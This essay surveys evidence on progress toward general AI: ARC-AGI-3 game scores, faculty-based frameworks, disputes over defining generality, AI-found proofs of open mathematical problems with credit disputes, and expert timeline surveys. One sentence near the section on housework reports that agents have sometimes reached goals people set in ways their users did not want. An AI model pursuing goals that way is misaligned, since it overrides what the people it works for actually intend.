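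ARC-AGI-3 replaced puzzles with games that come without instructions. One of them, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can use at most five keys, press an undo button and click on a cell. The player has to discover what the controls do, what a guard does and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy enough for the player to learn the basics, and later levels combine them with new mechanics. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people playing the game for the first time, so trying everything at random earns very little. Thinking between moves does not count as an action.

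In March 2026, frontier systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% later that year, for about $26,000, when it could carry only its own written notes through a game. With OpenAI's software preserving its hidden reasoning between moves and condensing long conversations, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. At its highest reasoning setting, with the same software, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. For comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

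| Test | People | Early AI result | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 30 seconds a puzzle | About 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | About 300 seconds a puzzle | 24% (2025 contest winner) | 95% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Most games take a few minutes | Below 1% (March 2026) | 99.9% |

The Astra scores in the table come from AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI* (2026), a leaderboard dated 10 November 2026. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ties with Astra on the leaderboard's first test but scores only 10.4% on the third, so a near-perfect score on the grid puzzles is weak evidence of how well a model will do on the games.

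The foundation suspects that some of the progress on the first two tests comes from training on similar puzzles. Gemini 3, for example, correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. *PotARCin* (2026) also questions whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related ones. Results on the games are harder to dismiss, because the designers rejected any game that resembled an existing one too closely, and ARC Prize itself had expected people to stay ahead on number of actions.

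Still, counting actions leaves out most of what Chollet wanted to count. Astra starts its first game after training on an enormous amount of text, and his formula would count some of that training as priors. How much depends on how much of the text is relevant to a maze with guards, which nobody knows how to measure. The result shows that a trained system can learn some unfamiliar things at least as quickly as people, but not that the whole process, including training, is nearly as efficient as a child's learning.

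### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of faculties from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over decades by finding which results on mental tests tend to rise and fall together. Each of the ten faculties is worth 10% of the total score.

| Faculty | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
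| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
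| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that folds into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Within each faculty, each narrower ability is worth a fixed number of points. Reasoning has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for understanding what other people know, one for planning and one for adaptation. GPT-5 lost two of the induction points and the one for adaptation. In the adaptation test, the subject has to sort cards by an unstated rule, with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so that graders can use the best tests available at the time. But graders have to use their own judgement, so two of them could reach different totals.

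The zero for memory storage is the most important number in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and say that a system with 90% overall and nothing for storage would have a kind of amnesia. Adding up the ten scores hides this weakness. If graders instead multiplied the scores and took the tenth root, GPT-5 would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weightings would be reasonable and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that Hendrycks and colleagues also had to choose how to adapt human tests for machines and what memory aids to allow, and that such choices can determine the result.

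The 57% score is now out of date. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there is no official score for the systems of late 2026. Their score would almost certainly be higher, at least for reasoning, given the gains on the ARC tests.

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, also has ten faculties but divides them differently. The first eight are perception, generation (which includes movement as well as speech and text), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition means knowing and controlling one's own thinking, for example by noticing that an answer is a guess. Executive functions include planning and resisting a tempting but wrong response. The last two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the others.

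To test a system, evaluators give it a broad set of private tasks, give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and calculate the percentage of those people it beats on each of ten faculties. Beating half of them on every faculty would suggest that the system could cope with many real situations. Reaching the 99th percentile on every faculty would mean matching almost anyone in the sample.

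This framework has two advantages over the 2025 score. Its human standard comes from testing real people instead of imagining a well-educated adult, and it doesn't combine the results into a total that could obscure weak faculties. But it is mostly a plan. The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, along with a public competition to build the missing tests.

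### The abilities most often named as missing

Learning on the job, which researchers call continual learning, means getting better at work by doing it. A new baker learns over some months which customers complain, which oven runs hot and how the owner likes things done. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so an agent has to keep whatever it learns in notes or in the text it reads next. Hendrycks and colleagues test a small part of this by asking a system to format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Astra clearly learns within a single ARC-AGI-3 game, and when it had access to a code interpreter it built a set of software tools for each one. But most of the games last only minutes, and the benchmark doesn't attempt what a proper test would do, which is to compare an agent's first week in a job with its sixth month.

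Lasting memory is narrower, since it only requires that the system can recall tomorrow what it saw today. The test is to tell it something, end the conversation and ask later. GPT-5 scored zero on this in 2025. Developers work around the problem by giving models very long inputs or a searchable store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions", and say that long inputs are expensive and fail once a task needs weeks of accumulated context. The objection seems too strict if the aim is to get work done, because people also rely on diaries and filing cabinets. Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when software preserved more of its earlier thinking, so such aids can help a lot, but performance can also depend heavily on them. Those scores concern memory within one game, not over weeks.

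The evidence has changed most for learning from few examples, the ability the ARC tests were built to measure. In the early contests, people did much better than machines. By late 2026, the best system had nearly perfect scores on all three ARC tests. Showing that machines still lack this ability would require a different test, perhaps one with messier material than coloured squares. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

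These tests barely cover physical skill. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested an exception, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, written before GPT-6, named making a sandwich as something frontier models couldn't do. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills because they want to measure cognitive ability. ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based so that reflexes don't matter. The high scores of 2026 therefore don't show whether AI has physical skill, and whether it needs physical skill to count as general depends on the definition.

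The last ability is judgement where success is hard to score, such as choosing a research topic, designing a house or running a company. Evaluators can ask experts to compare answers without knowing who wrote them, or wait to see how a decision turns out. But experts often disagree, and outcomes take time and depend partly on luck. Training has the same difficulty, because reinforcement learning needs something to reward. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation said that reasoning models could automate work in any field where they had enough background knowledge and an exact measure of correctness, but expected them to struggle elsewhere. After Astra's result, ARC Prize was still considering how to test open-ended innovation, so in late 2026 this ability had no score comparable to those for games and puzzles.

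### Does general AI already exist?

In a comment in *Nature* in early 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued that language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they point out that no human being is always right or good at everything, and that Stephen Hawking's intelligence didn't depend on his being able to move. They judge models as people judge one another, by increasingly demanding evidence, which they divide into three tiers. The first tier is ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 Turing test judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several subjects. The third is revolutionary discovery, which very few people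 achieve. Chen and colleagues say models have reached the first two tiers, which is more than most people have done.

The argument works well against anyone who holds machines to standards that people fail, but less well on memory. An adult who could form no new lasting memories would still be intelligent, but the impairment would matter to most employers, and the economic and learning-based definitions largely concern abilities that such a person would lack. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the four for treating "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same. The criticism is fair because the second term has picked up requirements about work and autonomy that the first never had.

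Others accept that general AI is possible but think important parts are missing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026, before GPT-6, that current systems were "nowhere near" it (Fortune, 2026). After testing Astra, ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming the model was general AI. It had already warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was general AI.

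People in this camp differ on what evidence they would accept. Hendrycks and colleagues would require full marks on all ten faculties. Under DeepMind's framework, a system would have to match people on every faculty, and even one at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny. ARC Prize describes its tests as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, and makes a new test when systems close the gap on the old one. This approach implies a reasonable stopping point, when nobody can design a fair new test that ordinary people pass and the best machines fail, though critics may call it moving the goalposts.

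Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, called general intelligence "complete BS" in December 2025, and Hassabis replied that he was "just plain incorrect", The Decoder reported. LeCun and his co-authors argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that people seem general only because they can't see what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, yet it isn't hard to write a program that easily beats him. Chollet similarly points out that people are nearly perfect at finding the shortest route through a few stops, but when asked for the longest they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

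Hassabis answers that LeCun is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. This argument proves too little, because Levin's search could also solve any checkable problem given enough time, yet it would be useless for everyday work. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that performance with limited resources is what matters.

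Goldfeder and colleagues' use of the No Free Lunch theorem is weaker, because most definitions of general AI require only the ability to solve problems people face, not every possible problem. They reply that a definition limited to human tasks shouldn't use the word "general". Chollet agrees that human intelligence is highly specialised by cosmic standards but still uses the word, treating generality as a matter of degree, so the two sides differ here mainly over vocabulary.

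Disputes over definitions reflect a real disagreement about whether one system can match the best specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't also fold laundry, because a system that divides its resources between the two tasks will do worse at each than a system that concentrates on it. But they allow an exception for a system that sends each task to the right specialised part, and most people would call such a system general.

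An article in *Science*, as described by the Cambridge research centre CHIA, also rejects the idea of a single ladder towards human-level AI, and would judge each system by whether its strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. LeCun and his co-authors still want one goal for the field. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at anything people can do and also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would judge a system by how quickly it picks up new skills. By that measure, Astra's game results should count as some evidence, since it usually needed fewer actions than people did. But the measure is meant for useful tasks, and they haven't yet defined which tasks are useful.

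## Open problems that AI systems have solved

Unlike the tests described so far, open problems in mathematics have no known answers, so an AI system can't have picked up the solutions from its training data. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. These are the closest real cases to giving a computer a problem and letting it work out the solution, although people did much more of the work in some than in others.

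### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid such as water or air. The open problem was whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a blowup. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

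In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official statement has four versions, and proving any one would settle the problem. In versions A and B, no outside force acts on the fluid and the motion always stays smooth. In C and D, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid and the motion can break down.

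OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's researchers decided to try the problem after hearing rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They had been training an internal model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so they set it to work on all the problems still open. They divided the agents into groups, gave the groups different versions of the problem, and let them run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

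The staff also steered the work. They first gave the agents some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, or resistance to flow. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours by finding a blowup with no outside force. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler solution. Partway through, they switched to a better-trained version of the model. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

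The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

The agents proved version C, and D as well. For a fluid of density 1 that can't be compressed, the main equation is:

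∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity and *f* the outside force. It is easy to invent a flow that blows up and then use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it. But that force normally blows up too, which amounts to pushing the fluid infinitely hard. The agents found a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin thread. As it speeds up, the other terms in the equation grow without limit but cancel so precisely that *f* stays smooth.

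GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. Lean is a programming language that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones.

### Who deserves the credit

The Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years producing blowups using an outside force. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out of the equations because they assume it doesn't affect whether a blowup can happen. About a year before OpenAI's result, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up the Spanish approach with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with him privately. They relied heavily on language models, and on 15 August they found a forced blowup for the Euler equations. The rumours that prompted OpenAI's effort were about this unpublished work.

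Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI had arrived at the forced version within days, when hardly anyone else was working on it. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex. La Opinión's *Por qué la IA podría reescribir las matemáticas tal como las conocemos* (2026) reports that they raised the possibility of plagiarism. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release, and points out that the Euler results differ because its agents used no outside force. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Live Science reported a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

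Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this, because the model is internal. La Opinión reports that Spain's Royal Mathematical Society complained that this secrecy also makes it hard to work out how much computing and human labour the work really took. But even by OpenAI's account, the agents had help beyond the problem statement. A rumour of success persuaded the company to try, and the staff told the agents which intermediate results to build on.

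On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force, the form of the problem most experts had in mind. AI did much of the work on that proof too, and a computer can check it, as the Fields medalist Terence Tao described that month.

### Thousands of problems and mostly one prompt

OpenAI steered its model much less for its next release. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 families of related results. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and averaged about three hours of compute per solution found. In the prompt, OpenAI told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". A group of mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, advised OpenAI on the release.

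One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns networks in which every point needs a colour and every link has a rule: the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. The conjecture is that, if P ≠ NP and there are enough colours, no fast method can tell networks where some colouring obeys nearly all the rules from networks where every colouring breaks nearly all of them.

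If some colouring obeys every rule, a computer can easily find one by trying each colour at one point and following the links from there. If every colouring breaks a few of the rules, this method can spread one mistake across the whole network.

The proof matters because many practical problems are at least as hard as the one it concerns. Suppose a bakery wants to divide its staff between two shifts so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible work apart. A method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division would. Researchers had already shown that if the conjecture were true, no fast method could guarantee a higher percentage unless P = NP. Now that the conjecture has been proved, this limit depends only on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

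Khot stated the problem and others worked out its consequences, but the model found the proof, and Lean verified a formal version. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, said the model had invented a completely new construction. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reported her view in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

Her opinion counts against two earlier explanations of AI's success. In the summer, Andrew Sutherland of MIT suggested that language models were finding easy solutions to problems that people had neglected because they wrongly assumed the problems were hard, as Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports. In September, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford said that AI extended what people could prove but showed no creative leap, according to La Nación's *Si la IA resuelve por sí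 sola problemas complejos*. Sutherland may well be right about some of the 372 families, but specialists had been working on the Unique Games Conjecture for more than twenty years, and an expert in the subject thought the central idea was new.

Even if every manuscript settled a different problem, the model left more than four-fifths of the list unsolved. OpenAI also withdrew three of the manuscripts, all from a group that had no Lean proofs.

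### The invariant subspace problem

An operator moves every point of a space by a linear rule, such as a rotation or a stretch. An invariant subspace is a smaller flat part of the space, such as a line or a plane, whose points never leave it. When a globe turns, for example, the line through its poles stays where it is. The open problem was whether every operator on a Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, has an invariant subspace. The exact question excludes the single point at the centre and the whole space, which are always invariant. It also requires the operator to be bounded, meaning that it can't stretch anything by more than some fixed factor, and the subspace to be closed, meaning that it contains all its limit points.

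Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes the long history of attempts to solve the invariant subspace problem. In 1973 Victor Lomonosov proved that the answer is yes for a large class of operators. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read showed that the answer is no in Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013 that the answer is yes for Hilbert spaces, but readers found a gap within days and they withdrew their paper. Enflo and Charles Neville separately claimed the same answer in 2023.

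An internal version of Anthropic's Claude found a bounded operator on a Hilbert space with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace, so the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) reports that Claude produced the proof on 14 November in Claude Tag, an assistant that runs in the workplace chat program Slack. Nine days earlier, while already working on the problem, Claude had read OpenAI's construction of an operator with no nontrivial hyperinvariant subspace, meaning a closed subspace that every operator commuting with the original maps into itself. That was an easier question, because an operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have invariant ones.

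Both constructions join larger and larger finite blocks. OpenAI kept its blocks apart using projections that commute with the operator. A projection picks out part of a space, and if it commutes with an operator, that part is invariant, so Claude needed a different method. It linked copies of the same block through tiny disturbances and took the limit as the blocks grew. It then showed by contradiction that no invariant subspace exists.

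Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and helped Claude improve the writing. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the company published it on 2 December as a five-page paper with Claude as the only author. Claude's paper acknowledges the debt to OpenAI.

The Lean version is only about 3,600 lines long. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement correctly expresses the invariant subspace problem. If someone had written the conditions for a Banach space by mistake, Lean would have accepted a result known since the 1980s. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore traced every term back to its definition and confirmed that the statement is about Hilbert spaces. The auditors also ran the proof through three separate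 checkers. As a further test, they made the claim false by deleting the word "closed", and Lean rejected the proof.

### Two more proofs from November

Early in November a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The theorem means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of its input than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported that the startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof passed verification in Lean, a proof-checking program, and Aaronson wrote that month that human experts had read and understood it.

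The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It holds that the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the primes, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with an internal version of Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports his account that he directed the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made technical advances beyond his own command of the subject.

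The formal proof ran to 17 million lines. According to Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026), the organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library declared their "full confidence" in it a day later. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay him the prize, because it wrote the rules before anyone expected AI to do such work.

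### How far the results generalise

The October release comes close to what Turing and McCarthy hoped for. The same model, mostly with the same prompt, solved problems in number theory, graph colouring, quantum physics and fast multiplication, and nobody wrote a program for any of them. After the Navier–Stokes result, the Fields medallist Gowers guessed in Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems* that a model capable of it "will be capable of doing lots of other things".

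But the problems had a lot in common. People had stated each of them precisely, often decades earlier, and the major proofs were in a form that a computer could check, which makes both searching and training much easier. Large amounts of compute also helped, though less than the Navier–Stokes effort suggests. Three hours per solution is modest, though that figure excludes training the model.

People have read too much into AI success in one demanding part of mathematics before. In *Grant Sanderson*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson expected the gold medal to be one more benchmark, and Patel now thinks Sanderson was right.

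Physics offers a less favourable case. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity and failed. That is weak evidence of a limit, because the Navier–Stokes effort used more than 300 times as many tokens. A more lasting difficulty is that physicists need experiments to choose between equally consistent theories, and using more agents to produce theories faster can't make a particle accelerator deliver results any sooner.

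Astra got a near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so unfamiliar video games are no longer a good example of what the best AI systems can't do, at least when the games are short and have fixed rules. Gemini 3.8 Flash still does badly on these games.

The mathematical results give almost no evidence about how well AI systems could do housework. A robot clearing a table has to recognise a glass, judge how hard to grip it and notice if it slips. It can't try 4,000 ways of carrying the glass and keep the one that works without many spare glasses or a very good simulation. Housework also has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the job was done correctly. The owner may want a half-finished jigsaw left on the table but not think to say so. In other kinds of work, agents have sometimes reached the goals people gave them in ways their users did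 not want.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the understanding that mathematicians want.

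The proxy worked well while people had to find the proofs, because solving a hard problem usually meant inventing ideas that were useful elsewhere, explaining them to colleagues and teaching them to students. A machine can produce the proof without any of that happening. La Nación reports that Tao, one of the signatories, said the problem gets solved but the lessons and new perspectives are missing. According to Defector, mathematicians have tended to come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so a machine that settles the old ones quickly could leave the field short of good questions.

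The race between companies can make this worse. Buckmaster apologised for the poor writing in his Euler paper with Alpöge, and said outside pressure had kept them from spending the weeks it needed.

The best reply to the medallists is that people can study a proof after a machine has found it. Within about two weeks, people had cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to 300,000, and in one version to 76,000. Defector reports that Fields medallists were beginning to understand it. The mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of Claude's operator within days. Knowing the answer also saves effort, since nobody needs to spend another decade trying to prove that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. La Opinión notes that the medallists acknowledged AI could deepen and speed up understanding, depending on the choices of those who control it.

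This reply is convincing for any single theorem. Many people who bring a problem to a computer also only want the answer, and a baker with a good delivery route doesn't need to know why it is the shortest. The reply is less convincing about how new mathematicians will be trained, if students used to learn by working on problems that a machine can now finish in an afternoon. OpenAI invited mathematicians to San Francisco in August to discuss this and other questions, on the assumption that AI would become superhuman at mathematics. Mint reports that they left without a solution.

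## What surveys and expert panels predict

The research group AI Impacts surveyed people who know the field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 about when AI will be able to do everything that people do. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave 2116 for what looks like nearly the same event.

### How three answers become a date

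In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year in one of six leading AI conferences or journals. The main question was when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible. HLMI is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to disregard whether anyone would use the machines.

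AI Impacts asked in two ways when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points to get a probability for every other year. With a shape *k* and a time scale θ, the chance of the event arriving around *t* years from now is proportional to *t*^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ). Among people who gave years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A curve with *k* = 1.5 and θ = 17 years gives chances of 10%, 50% and 88% at those times. A gamma distribution usually can't match all three points exactly because it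 has only two adjustable numbers.

Finally, Grace and colleagues averaged the curves. For each year, they took the mean of everyone's probabilities, and they published the year in which this mean reaches 50%. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35%, although two of the three think it very unlikely. A mean of 50% therefore doesn't imply that the typical researcher thinks the odds are even.

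Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers to test how much these choices matter. The gamma curves sometimes fitted badly. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Even so, the overall dates hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that pass exactly through all three points.

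Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean made more difference. The median gives lower probabilities for early years and higher ones for late years, because the few respondents who expect HLMI very soon, or doubt it will ever arrive, no longer shift the result. Adamczewski preferred the median but had very low confidence that it was an improvement. Averaging the years themselves is clearly worse, since some respondents wrote enormous numbers. On a related question about occupations, the mean answer for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years and the median was 70.

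### Every task or every occupation

That related question concerned full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and again only feasibility matters. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation. A consistent forecaster should therefore expect FAOL at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier, but researchers put it 69 years later.

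The table shows the median raw answers from Adamczewski's reanalysis.

| What AI Impacts asked for | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap doesn't come from asking different kinds of researcher. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted. This could explain some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if respondents expected a very long disruption.

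The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last. Someone who has just imagined a robot surgeon may well give a later date than someone who has only read "every task". When testing the questions, Grace and colleagues also found that people might think of physical work only when asked about occupations, or might give the date when employers would actually replace their staff.

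Asked which occupations were likely to be among the last automated, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Only 56 named a healthcare job. Many of these AI researchers evidently expected work like their own to be among the last automated, and AI has since made some of its most striking advances in mathematics.

Answers also depended on whether AI Impacts asked for a year or a probability. For HLMI, the combined curve reached 50% after 17 years among people who gave years and after 34 among people who gave probabilities. The median answers for FAOL are even harder to reconcile. People who gave years put the chance at 10% in 40 years and 50% in 70, while people who gave probabilities put it at 10% within 50 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which way of asking is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

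Adamczewski went further and combined HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question, again with equal weight.

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median of exact curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's calculation puts the median date for full automation of labor (FAOL) at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The mean probability doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because opinion is split. For dates around 2100, one large group of respondents thought FAOL almost certain and another thought it almost impossible, and a sizeable minority near zero keeps the mean down.

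The combined date of 2073 is a compromise between conflicting answers and shouldn't be taken as what researchers believe. Still, Adamczewski had a good reason for wanting one headline figure. Among 20 works that cited the survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates, and none gave only the later FAOL date. Adamczewski would rather people quoted a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even that range doesn't show how much respondents disagreed, since the middle half of them put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

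### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
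|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2016, respondents put HLMI at 2061, and that date changed by only one year in the 2022 survey. It then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts also invited authors from six venues in 2023 instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinion. The shift appeared under both ways of asking the question, since even the respondents who gave probabilities put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years overall in the 2022 survey.

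Because AI Impacts kept its questions almost the same, changes in the predicted dates from one survey to the next are more trustworthy than the dates themselves. Whatever makes people predict later dates for occupations than for tasks presumably affected every survey. But the newest answers are already old, because researchers gave them 21 months before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, and no AI Impacts survey has yet recorded how their expectations changed afterwards.

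### A panel with a stricter definition

More recent expert forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every month the institute surveys computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. General AI, as the question defined it, is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

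- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
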